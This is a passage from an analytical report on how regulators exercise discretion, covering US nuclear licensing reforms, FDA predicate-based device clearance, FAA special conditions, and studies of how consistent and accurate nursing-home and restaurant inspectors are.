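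Such disagreements have occurred at the NRC. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the agency's backfitting in the 1980s and found that staff still disagreed over what counted as a backfit. Individual NRC units raised safety concerns, and utilities believed they had to address these concerns to get approval to operate. In effect, reviewers' opinions had become requirements without anyone deciding that they should. In these cases the NRC had not analysed the costs and benefits in detail or determined whether the change would add substantial protection. The NRC itself found that such changes had not always made plants safer.

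### What a court will decide

An operator that loses this argument could go to court, but a judge is unlikely to decide whether the plant needs a third cooling system. Courts have traditionally left such technical judgements to the agency and decided questions of law themselves.

The 1987 case shows how courts then divided legal questions between themselves and agencies. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was permissible. The D.C. Circuit read a later ruling as limiting this deference to cases in which an agency applies a legal standard to particular facts. The judges decided for themselves whether the NRC may consider costs, because that was purely a question of what the Act means. They left the NRC to decide which safety measures adequate protection requires.

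In 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now reach their own view of what a statute means, even where it is ambiguous. The effect on reactor safety is probably limited, because the ruling left in place deferential review of an agency's factual findings, and the Court recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion by using flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". "Adequate" seems to be another such word. If so, the NRC would still have wide discretion to decide that two cooling systems are enough, provided that it explains its decision and considers the evidence. It would find it harder to defend a doubtful reading of the Act, for instance on the role of costs.

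### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The resulting reforms have kept the words "adequate protection" but changed how applicants show that they provide it.

The largest completed change is Part 53, a new licensing route that took effect in April 2026. Applicants can still use the older routes. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports that Part 53 omits the general design criteria. Applicants instead assess for themselves how their design could fail and what would protect the public. Part 53 also drops the single-failure criterion. The NRC explains in *Part 53* that this criterion is applied to a component without explicitly considering how much the component matters to the overall risk.

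Part 53 keeps a dose limit of 25 rem (250 millisieverts) over two hours at the edge of the plant's exclusion area for the accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand. It sets no number for other, mostly less likely events. For those, the applicant has to meet risk objectives that are "acceptable to" the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety". As K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains, applicants propose the risk measures and objectives themselves. This is close to the British approach, in which the company proposes the criteria and the regulator judges whether they are good enough. In the cooling example, a reviewer who wanted more backup could no longer cite the single-failure criterion and would have to challenge the applicant's risk objectives or its analysis.

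For unusual reactors, the increase in discretion is smaller than it looks. The older rules were mainly written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for their designs, and each exemption also called for a judgement. In POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh calls exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable". The NRC (2026) has also drafted a guide to risk measures and objectives that its staff would accept, and took comments on it until 21 September 2026. Once final, the guide could work as a safe harbour, giving a published answer to much of what Part 53 leaves to judgement. Another proposal, issued in July 2026, would add risk-based alternatives to fixed requirements in the older routes.

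The NRC wants to reduce discretion in radiation protection. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency has concluded that its current standards are too subjective and lead to overly conservative assessments. It proposes to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a phrase that ONR treats as equivalent to its own ALARP. The president's order had asked the NRC to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC considered but rejected a pure "go/no-go" system because the evidence does not support a threshold below which radiation is categorically safe. It would keep its dose limits and adopt a "graded approach to dose management".

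Part 53 will work only if the NRC has people who can tell a sound risk analysis from a weak one. Those people will have less time, because new rules that apply from December 2026 set strict deadlines for completing contested licence hearings. The agency is also losing staff faster than usual, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. A junior reviewer can check a design against the single-failure criterion, but deciding whether a company's own risk objectives provide "an appropriate level of safety" takes much more experience.

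## Comparison with accepted products and criteria written for one case

A reviewer who cannot say how safe a product has to be may still be able to judge whether it is as safe as one already in use. Regulators in several industries accept products on that basis. When nothing comparable exists, they can write a criterion for that one product, and later products may then have to meet it too.

### Four kinds of comparison

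| Method | What the applicant must show | Who picks the comparator | What reviewers take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial equivalence (US medical devices) | The device has the same use as an earlier one and is as safe and effective | The manufacturer proposes it and the regulator decides whether it is valid | The earlier device is safe and effective |
| Equivalent level of safety (US aviation) | Other features make up for a rule that the aircraft does not meet literally | Nobody, because the comparator is the rule | The rule provides enough safety |
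| Similar reference system (European railways) | The system controls the same hazards at least as well as one already in service | The company making the change, with a check by an independent assessor | The reference system's good record will carry over |
| Comparative design (fire engineering) | The building is at least as safe as one that follows the building code | The designer, if the approving authority agrees | The code makes buildings safe enough |

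Substantial equivalence is the main American route for new medical devices. Under section 510(k) of federal device law, the manufacturer names a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Marcus, Payne and colleagues (2016), in *Regulatory approval of new medical devices*, searched the FDA's records for 218 new devices described in clinical studies. The agency had allowed 99 of them onto the market, 78 through 510(k).

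FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) describes a legal test with two steps. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most manufacturers do this without testing the device on patients. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) puts the share of 510(k) applications with any clinical data at 10–15%. 510(k) reviews took 54 days on average in 2006, compared with 283 for premarket approval, which requires manufacturers to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly.

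The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can certify an aircraft that misses a requirement if other factors provide an equivalent level of safety. For example, American rules call for exit signs with red letters on a white background, but the FAA has accepted green signs showing a running figure. The comparator is the rule itself, so the applicant can't choose a weak one. But the reviewer must work out how much safety the rule provides, which its text may not explain.

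The European Union's 2013 regulation on railway risk assessment allows a company to compare a new system with one in service, but only if the two have similar functions and interfaces and operate in similar conditions. The older system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Where the new system differs from the old one, the company must show separately that it is at least as safe. American medical device law does not require the older product to still qualify for approval, so a device from before 1976 can serve as a predicate even if the FDA would want much more evidence for it now.

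Fire engineers compare designs by modelling the same fire in two buildings. Suppose a code allows a walk of at most 45 metres to an exit, and an architect wants 60 metres under a much higher ceiling. In a hall that follows the code, smoke reaches head height after 4 minutes and everyone is out after 3. In the proposed hall, the smoke takes 7 minutes and the evacuation 4. The margin grows from 1 minute to 3, so the design passes without anyone having to set a minimum margin.

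The result depends on which hall the designer chooses for comparison. A design with a margin of 15 seconds would pass if it were compared with another hall that follows the code but has a margin of only 10 seconds. Spinardi (2016), in *Fire safety regulation*, points out that nobody knows how well the code's prescriptive rules perform, even though British fire deaths have fallen to their lowest level in living memory. He also warns that reviewers in building control often know less about fire modelling than the engineers whose work they approve.

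### Choosing the comparator

The choice of a predicate can determine which evidence counts. Hines and colleagues describe the Menaflex, an implant the company ReGen made to replace damaged knee cartilage. In ReGen's two-year randomised trial, the implant showed no benefit on any of the three main clinical outcomes. The company then applied through 510(k), claiming the implant was a surgical mesh, like those surgeons use to repair hernias.

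The FDA twice refused to clear ReGen's knee implant, then cleared it in December 2008, although one of the agency's reviewers had pointed out that none of the meshes used for comparison went into a weight-bearing joint. ReGen had urged an advisory committee to consider how the implant functioned as a mesh "and not the ultimate clinical outcome". If a knee implant is judged as a mesh, the important evidence is the strength of the material and how well it holds a stitch, and a failed trial in knees matters little.

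In 2009, the FDA criticised its own handling of the case, including its giving in to pressure from the company and its supporters in Congress. It rescinded the clearance in 2011, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the agency had used the wrong procedure.

A manufacturer could also take different features from different predicates. *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), published by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, describes how the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, in 2008. Earlier implants had a similar surface, a metal-on-metal joint or a large head, but none combined all three. If reviewers check each feature against a different implant, they never examine how the features work together. An Australian registry showed the ASR XL's high failure rate after nine months, and DePuy eventually recalled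 it.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's ancestry through 95 devices to three hip implants from before 1976. RAPS reports that manufacturers had long since abandoned those three because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hip implants. The researchers concluded that nobody had shown the new implant to be safe and effective, and that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem.

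The FDA has since replaced a 1986 memorandum with *The 510(k) Program* (2014), which made "split predicates" like these unacceptable, as Bierman and Buenafe explain in *Medical Device Update*. But manufacturers may still use a predicate that its maker has voluntarily withdrawn. The law excludes only devices that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded.

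The FDA's 2023 draft would discourage manufacturers from choosing predicates with design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems. The agency earlier considered drawing attention to predicates more than ten years old, but dropped the idea after public comments. An old implant may have decades of reassuring data, while old software may lack modern security. The draft is only a recommendation, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists it as "Under Construction".

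Manufacturers have commercial reasons to choose predicates carefully. Market Business News' *How medical device startups describe their products may affect clearance times* reports a study of 239 venture-backed companies, whose first products tended to clear sooner when the company compared them with a small set of established devices. This is only an association, and companies with simpler products may find it easier to name a few good predicates.

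### Ten small steps

Even a well-chosen predicate doesn't prevent a gradual decline over several generations of devices. Suppose reviewers accept any device that performs no more than 3% worse than its predicate, and every manufacturer uses the full allowance. After n generations, performance relative to the original is:

0.97ⁿ

This comes to about 81% after seven generations, 74% after ten and just under half after 23, even though every reviewer in the chain could truthfully report a difference of only 3%.

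American law does not give manufacturers such an allowance, since a new device must be as safe and effective as its predicate. But a device with a 3% loss can still pass if the tests can't reliably detect a loss that small. The FDA also accepts some trade-offs. According to RAPS, the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) does not require a new device to have the same balance of benefits and risks as its predicate.

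Losses accumulate only if most changes go in the same direction. A product that gets 3% worse five times and 3% better five times keeps about 99.5% of its original performance. Competition probably pushes manufacturers to improve what surgeons notice, such as how easy a mesh is to handle, but has less effect on how often the mesh fails after eight years. Drift is therefore most likely in qualities that buyers can't easily observe.

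A regulator could stop the drift by comparing every device with a fixed reference as well as with its predicate. If no device may perform below 95% of the original, a second 3% drop would fail because it would leave performance at 94.1%. The regulator would then have written an acceptance criterion, and would have to update it as the original became obsolete.

A device's function can also drift over a series of clearances, which Hines and colleagues call "predicate creep". In their example, a system that screened for illegal drugs, cleared in 1995, led to software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders in 2005. That software was then the predicate for a test, cleared in 2008, that helps identify where a tumour originated. All three diagnostic products use a computer to compare a sample with a database, but a good record in detecting drugs is weak evidence of accuracy in identifying cancers.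 Hines and colleagues worked for the campaign group Public Citizen and chose their cases to illustrate weaknesses, so these examples don't show how common the problem is.

Some chains of predicate devices combine many different technologies. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, to a network of 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories. The devices included freezing instruments, an operating table and a surgical sponge. The FDA probably asked for additional tests of the robot itself, so the variety of its predicates alone does not show that the review was weak.

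### The ancestry of surgical mesh

The most complete family tree is for surgical mesh, which surgeons implant to support weak tissue. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traces the predicates of the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015, as far back as public records allowed. A typical mesh named only one predicate, but that predicate had its own, and the median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Nearly all the devices in the network descended from six meshes sold before 1976, when manufacturers did not yet have to show that devices were safe and effective. One of them, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants.

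Zargar and Carr then looked for evidence about the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each and found no clinical data for any of them in the FDA's public records. The agency may hold unpublished data, and the researchers could not identify the predicates in 128 cases.

Twelve of the 74 recent meshes with known predicates descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. Those three had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, long enough for other companies to use them as predicates. A flaw could spread this way, but a descendant doesn't necessarily have the same flaw. Zargar and Carr did not examine whether these 12 meshes harmed more patients than others, and their findings don't show how often flaws spread.

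For years, the FDA cleared transvaginal mesh for pelvic organ prolapse by comparing new products with earlier meshes. Med-Tech News' *Women with mesh devices harmed due to lack of regulation* reports that Oxford researchers found no clinical trial data at the time of clearance for 61 mesh devices. In 2016, the FDA moved prolapse mesh into its highest risk class, which required manufacturers to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly. In 2019, it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling these products because they had not done so.

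A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the whole 510(k) programme in 2011. It concluded that the process generally cannot establish that a device is safe and effective, because the FDA never assessed most of the original predicates for either. The committee recommended replacing 510(k), but the FDA kept it.

The case against comparison is weaker for small changes to a well-understood product. Lefkovich and Rothenberg report that most academics think comparison with a single predicate provides significant assurance in most cases, and that laboratory tests usually control the risk from small differences. Experience with airliners supports this view. Spinardi quotes the sociologist John Downer, who says that reliability assessments of new aircraft draw heavily on data from earlier designs. This works because manufacturers change little from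 one generation to the next and often wait until a technology is proven elsewhere, such as in military aircraft. The earlier designs also have long and carefully recorded service histories, which many old medical devices lack.

### Special conditions for one aircraft

When a manufacturer introduces something new, the FAA may have no suitable aviation rule. It then writes special conditions, which are legally binding requirements for a particular model. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations, so the FAA still relies on a comparison.

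Boeing's 787 needed special conditions for its lithium-ion batteries because the FAA had written its battery rules for older types, lead-acid and nickel-cadmium. Lithium-ion batteries can overheat in a self-sustaining reaction, and the liquid inside them can burn. The FAA proposed conditions for the 787 in 2007, invited comments and issued nine that October. Among other things, Boeing had to prevent uncontrolled rises in temperature and pressure, stop dangerous gases from accumulating and ensure that an overheating battery would disconnect from its charger.

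These conditions filled the gap in the rules, but the FAA still had to judge whether Boeing's batteries met them. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within ten days, and the FAA grounded the aircraft. The whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours when the batteries failed. At Boeing's estimated rate, the expected number of failures by then was below 0.01.

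The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had wrongly assumed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others, and that the FAA had not noticed the weakness. The FAA had identified the right hazard in its conditions, but it was wrong to accept the evidence that Boeing had dealt with that hazard.

Special conditions apply only to the aircraft model named in them, but the FAA often reuses the wording when another aircraft has the same feature. Industry bodies can add detailed tests as experience grows. One did so for lithium batteries in 2008, after the FAA had issued the 787's conditions. If the feature becomes common enough, the FAA can amend its general regulations, turning a judgement about one aircraft into a codified standard for all aircraft.

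### De Novo classification

The FDA turns a single decision into a standard more quickly. Through its De Novo route, it can authorise a low- or moderate-risk device that has no valid predicate. The authorisation creates a new category of device and usually sets special controls, which are requirements for every device in that category. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that the new device can then serve as a predicate. Later manufacturers use 510(k) and must both show equivalence and meet the special controls.

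Neuronetics, which makes a magnetic stimulation device for depression, first applied through 510(k) and named electroconvulsive therapy as the predicate. Electroconvulsive therapy uses an electric current to cause a seizure, while Neuronetics' device applies a magnetic field to part of the brain and is meant to avoid one. The company had tested its device against a sham treatment for nine weeks, but Hines and colleagues report that it offered no study comparing the device with electroconvulsive therapy.

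Patients who received the real treatment did 1.7 points better on a 60-point scale, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The result became significant (p = 0.038) only after the company excluded six patients who had met the trial's original entry criteria. Advisory committee members described the effect as "perhaps marginal, borderline, questionable", and the FDA decided the device was not equivalent to electroconvulsive therapy.

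At the time, a manufacturer could apply for De Novo classification only after the FDA had rejected its 510(k) application, a condition that Congress removed in 2012. Neuronetics applied for a narrower group of patients, which it had identified by reanalysing the trial data. The FDA authorised the device in 2008. Three years later, it published a regulation for the whole category, with a special controls guidance covering risks such as seizures and hearing loss. The regulation defined the category as devices for patients whom at least one antidepressant had not helped.

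So the first applicant's choice of patients became part of the definition that later manufacturers had to work with. Its device also became the predicate, and they could point to its accepted benefit instead of proving one themselves. If that benefit had not been real, the whole category could have been accepted by mistake. In a publicly funded trial of 190 patients, published in 2010, depression went into remission in 14% of those who received real stimulation and 5% of those who received the sham. This result was more encouraging, so the FDA may have made the right decision in 2008, although the evidence it had then was weak.

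A first applicant that has already paid for a large trial may want strict controls that require its competitors to run one too, and an applicant with an unusual design may favour tests that suit it. Stern found that the first device of its kind waits longer for approval, which gives its maker another reason to seek an advantage in return. Reviewers can also favour the first applicant unintentionally, because its product is the only one they have examined and its staff usually know the most about it.

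Competitors can challenge this influence more easily in aviation than in medical devices. The FAA normally publishes proposed special conditions for comment, although it may skip this step if it has already consulted on nearly identical wording. The FDA issues its De Novo controls without first consulting the public, so other manufacturers usually don't see them until they are in force.

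## Whether experts agree, and whether they are right

The 787's batteries showed that a regulator can write sound requirements and still misjudge whether a product meets them, so the quality of its judgement matters. Reviewers may be consistent without being accurate. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) illustrates the difference with a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long and so gives the same wrong reading every time.

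Much of the evidence on consistency comes from studies of nursing home and restaurant inspectors, who visit so many similar places that researchers can compare their verdicts. Few other regulators have allowed such studies. Braithwaite and Braithwaite knew of almost no data on any other inspectorate, and thought agencies feared giving defence lawyers proof that verdicts were arbitrary.

### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

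Australia introduced new standards for nursing homes in 1987, after a series of scandals. Governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups negotiated the 31 standards, most of which were very broad. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a homelike environment. Critics called them "motherhood statements", and Braithwaite and Braithwaite agreed at the time. The Braithwaites were embarrassed to describe the standards to American regulators and assumed that nobody could apply them consistently.

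They then tested it on a sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. While an official team of two or three people inspected a home, an experienced nurse inspected it alone, without discussing the standards with them. The team and the nurse each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", and compared their ratings only afterwards.

On the homelike environment, the nurse and the team gave the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they had heard each other's evidence. When the researchers added up the ratings for each home, the two sides' totals had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. About half of the disagreements arose because the two sides had collected different information, and the rest because they interpreted the standard differently. In a separate check, 410 directors of nursing rated their own homes soon after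 an inspection. They were somewhat more lenient than the inspectors but matched them on 92% of ratings.

American inspectors did much worse. Most of them had to enforce more than a thousand federal and state rules. In one study, a federal team visited 20 nursing homes about a month after Wisconsin's own inspectors. Together, the two teams cited 437 deficiencies, but only 8% were cited by both. In a study of 21 homes in Tennessee, a second team arrived one day after the first and cited only 25% of the rules that the first team had cited. In both studies the second team found more problems than the first, so corrections made between visits can't fully explain the disagreement.

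Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries and concluded that the American inspectors were competent but had an impossible job. Nobody can check a thousand rules in one visit, so inspectors forgot some rules and cited a familiar few. They usually noticed a problem first and then searched for a rule to cite it under, so the same problem could appear under one rule, several, or none. The team leader then ticked "met" for all the remaining rules without reading them. One team marked every dietary rule as met because the problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. A dietician came back two weeks later and failed the home on many of them.

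The Australian teams had few enough standards to discuss each one. They listed the evidence for and against it and had to justify the rating to the home's managers, so they could not skip a standard unnoticed. They also judged each standard by its effect on residents, which can settle arguments that the wording of a rule leaves open. In Chicago, an inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which the rules prohibited. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving either would have been upsetting, so he ignored the violation. But he warned the managers that a colleague might cite it.

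On this account, the long list of rules gave American inspectors more discretion. An inspector who thought a home was trying hard could cite a problem under a minor rule with no real consequences, and a less impressed inspector could write it up as a repeat violation.

### How far the nursing-home result goes

Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that American inspection may be no less reliable than Australian inspection. The studies were small, and the two countries differed in more than the length of their rule books. For example, 93% of Australia's directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards, which may have helped everyone read them the same way. The Australian study also compared inspectors only within a state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite believed from their fieldwork that inspectors from different states disagreed seriously.

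The American results also varied a great deal from study to study. When two teams visited 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts at the same time, they agreed on 58% of all the deficiencies, compared with 8% in the Wisconsin study. The independent team also found 84% of the deficiencies the state team found, compared with 25% in Tennessee. All these inspectors worked with long lists of rules, so the length of the list can't be the whole explanation. A one-day gap between visits also seems too short to explain the poor result in Tennessee.

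A British study of residential care homes had a result between those of the two countries. Inspectors visited 48 homes twice, four weeks apart, and their ratings had a reliability coefficient of 0.38. The coefficient rose to 0.67 when the researchers kept only the items that inspectors had rated consistently, but choosing items this way makes the result look better than it would be in a new set of homes.

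Detailed rules can make officials more consistent in other fields. Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, cite research on criminal sentencing in which rules reduced the differences between judges, and evidence that overly complex rules can increase differences between officials. A judge usually sentences one person at a time and can look up the rules that apply, while a nursing-home inspector has to decide which of a thousand rules to think about. The nursing-home studies are therefore better evidence against having too many rules than against having precise ones.

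### What agreement figures measure

The Australian and American studies also count agreement differently. The Australian percentages include every standard that both sides considered met, while the American ones cover only the deficiencies and leave out the hundreds of rules that neither team cited.

Suppose two teams check 500 rules. Each cites 20 violations, but only 5 of them are the same, so the second team has confirmed 25% of the first team's citations. The teams also agree about the 465 rules that neither cited, which brings their overall agreement to 470 rules, or 94%. Both figures describe the same two visits, so a critic of the inspectors could quote the 25% and their employer could quote the 94%.

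High percentages like this are easy to reach when nearly everything passes. Kappa, the statistic that AI evaluators use to compare graders, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the ratings of a homelike environment are simplified to pass or fail, the kappa for their 88% agreement depends on how often each rater passes a home. If each rater passes 90% of homes, then by chance alone both would pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. If each rater passes only half of the homes, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.76. In the example with 500 rules, the 94% agreement gives a kappa of 0.22.

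Braithwaite and Braithwaite anticipated this objection, and chance does not explain the Australian result. Their sample leaned towards homes with problems, which on average met only 18 of the 31 standards. At that pass rate, 88% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.75. The two sides also agreed about failures as often as about passes.

The figure of 0.93 needs more caution, because errors tend to cancel out when 31 ratings are added up. If every standard reflected the overall quality of the home equally well and the raters' errors were independent, a correlation of only 0.3 between raters on each standard would produce 0.93 for the total. Two inspectors can agree closely on which homes are good while often disagreeing about a particular standard. That is reassuring if the regulator acts on the total, but much less so if it penalises a home over one standard.

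Kappa can mislead too. Suppose two equally good inspectors each give the wrong verdict on 5% of products, independently of each other, whether the product is good or bad:

| Share of products that are bad | Agreement | Kappa | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 68% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 28% |

The inspectors are equally skilled in every row, yet kappa drops from 0.81 to 0.25 as bad products become rarer. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that inspectors are poor, but it is a sign that their rejections may be unreliable. When only 2% of products are bad, most of the products the inspectors reject are good, because even a small error rate across so many good products leads to more wrong rejections than there are bad products. A regulator that compares its reviewers with those of another agency should first check whether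 the two agencies see similar applicants.

### Restaurant inspections in King County

Differences in visits, homes and teams complicate all comparisons between nursing-home studies. Ho avoided much of this problem in *Does peer review work?*, a randomised trial in which inspectors looked at the same kitchen at the same time. He ran it from 2014 with the health department of Seattle and King County, in Washington State. Half of the food inspectors, chosen at random, spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a randomly selected colleague. Each inspector scored the violations separately, then the two compared results.

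*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that restaurant inspectors disagreed nearly 60% of the time and cited major items differently even when they agreed about the risks. Two inspectors watched staff at one restaurant make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether this was a violation. The model food code, which local codes draw on, is nearly 800 pages long.

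The 60% figure is the share of inspections in which the pair differed on at least one major item, not the share of items on which they differed. If the form has 25 major items and disagreements about them are independent, two inspectors who agree on each item 96.4% of the time will still differ on at least one item in 60% of inspections. King County's inspectors may therefore have been no less consistent than the Australian teams.

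But even one item can matter to a restaurant. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports on a study in which inspectors found an average of 2.4 violations per visit, so one more or one fewer changes that total by 42%. Inspectors also cited fewer violations at each successive visit of the day. The researchers attributed this to fatigue, since an inspector has to document each violation and sometimes defend it to the staff. A restaurant's score therefore depends partly on who the inspector is and how late in the inspector's day the visit falls.

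Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that the two halves of the staff had carried out on their own. The peer-review group detected 17 to 19% more violations than the control group. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the differences between inspectors shrank, though they remained substantial. The peer-review group had also met every week for discussion and training on difficult items, so the trial can't separate the effect of watching a colleague from that of the meetings. King County nevertheless made peer review a regular practice.

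The county had earlier unintentionally tested a simpler remedy, a checklist. Until 2005, its inspectors wrote down whatever violations they noticed. A new form then required them to mark each critical item as "in" or "out" of compliance, but they still recorded other items from memory. Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018), in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, compared the two groups of items before and after the change, so that any general shift in hygiene or enforcement would affect both. They used 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors and limited the comparison to the 15 items whose content had not changed.

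The checklist had no detectable effect on how often inspectors cited a violation, or on how much they differed from one another. They cited critical items in 1.2% of inspections before the change and 1.1% afterwards, while the rate for other items went from 4.4% to 4.2%. The sample was large enough to rule out a substantial improvement. If inspectors had been overlooking critical violations, the checklist should have reminded them, and the citation rate for those items should have risen.

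The exception was a requirement for staff training, which the county reclassified as critical and moved close to the top of the form. Citations for it rose from 7.5% to 11% of inspections, although the requirement itself had not changed. Inspectors seem to have paid more attention to it because the county had signalled that it was important. But Ho and colleagues found only mixed evidence that training every worker improves hygiene, so the extra citations may not have made anyone safer.

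The checklist study tested a new form alone, without extra training on its 15 items, and the inspectors were mostly experienced, with settled habits. Surgical checklists have a better record, but hospitals usually introduce them along with training and changes in teamwork, which may account for some of the benefit. In King County, inspectors disagreed largely because they interpreted the code differently and judged the seriousness of risks differently. Talking with a colleague might resolve such differences, but a checklist does not.

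### Other kinds of expert

Ho lists much larger differences among officials who decide more complicated cases. In New York, one immigration judge granted asylum in 6% of cases and another in 91%, although the office assigned cases without regard to their merits. In a study of forty nuclear inspectors, the share of violations each detected ranged from under 10% to over 60%.

Scientists who review each other's papers also work without a numerical pass mark. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025) describes the reliability of peer review as low because reviewers of the same work often disagree. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau) reviews experiments on peer review and finds that it filters out weak work more dependably than it ranks strong work.

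*Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* found a similar pattern among King County's restaurant inspectors, who cited critical violations much more reliably than minor ones. Experts may therefore agree well on plainly unacceptable products and still disagree about borderline ones. Average agreement across all applications will hide the disagreement over borderline products, which are the ones companies and regulators argue about.

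### Agreement among people who are wrong

When two reviewers disagree about a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. The average error rate is therefore at least half the rate of disagreement. If pairs of reviewers give opposite verdicts on 26% of applications, they are wrong at least 13% of the time on average. In the earlier example based on Kaplow's theory, that error rate was enough to make a written rule worthwhile from the twentieth case. An agency that does not know its reviewers' error rate can find this minimum by giving some files to two reviewers.

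Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are right, because they may all be making the same mistake. King County's inspectors cited hand-washing violations in 3% of inspections. Inspectors from the FDA, which publishes the model food code, observed them in 76% of their visits. The FDA visited other restaurants, and its visits may have differed in length and purpose. But if 76% were also the true rate in King County, local inspectors were missing about 96% of the violations. Two inspectors who each cite hand-washing violations in 3% of their visits must still agree in at least 94% of cases.

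In that light, the 17 to 19% rise in detections after peer review was probably an improvement in accuracy as well as consistency. The trial did not establish this directly, since nobody knew the true number of violations. Consistency can also increase because strict inspectors become more lenient, which makes the verdicts worse.

The Australian nursing-home inspectors may have agreed partly because none of them checked very thoroughly. To find out whether residents controlled their own money, inspectors asked staff how the accounts worked, looked at some documents and talked to residents. Braithwaite and Braithwaite point out that an inspector who carried out a full audit might find fraud that the others had missed, which would make that inspector's rating more accurate but reduce agreement among inspectors. American inspectors watched nurses giving out medicines and often found errors in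 10% or more of cases, a kind of problem the Australian visits consistently missed.

It is also hard to show that better inspection verdicts prevent harm. Ho and Elias describe the evidence on whether inspection scores are related to food poisoning outbreaks as mixed. In 2017, King County began introducing public restaurant ratings based on inspections, and staggered the start so that researchers could measure the effect. After eighteen months, they had found no appreciable effect on food-related illness or hospital admissions. But inspectors had become less willing to cite critical violations now that a citation could lower a restaurant's public rating. Inspectors may therefore be less honest when their verdicts have greater consequences for the business.

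Some regulatory questions, such as whether the cost of a third cooling system is grossly disproportionate to its safety benefit, have no right answer, so a study could measure only how often reviewers disagree. The factual parts of a verdict, such as how often a cooling system will fail, can be accurate or inaccurate.

### When experience produces skill

Many experienced people trust their intuition on factual questions, and some are right to. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to establish which ones. Kahneman had studied errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but found that they had mostly studied different kinds of work.

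Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition is trustworthy only when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough for visible cues to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions, because burning buildings behave in fairly regular ways and a commander who misreads a fire usually finds out within minutes. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts also get feedback, but the cues available to them predict too little for experience to help much.

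An expert who gets misleading feedback can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a physician in the early twentieth century who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was infecting the people he examined.

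Asking the expert won't tell these situations apart, because people feel about as confident in a mistaken belief as in a learned skill. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise looking at the expert's environment and record. They also observe that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and poor at others without noticing where the skill ends. A textile inspector who has graded hundreds of reference samples and learned the correct answers has good reason to trust her eye for fading. She may have no such basis for judging whether customers will accept "moderate" fading.

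### Experts against formulas

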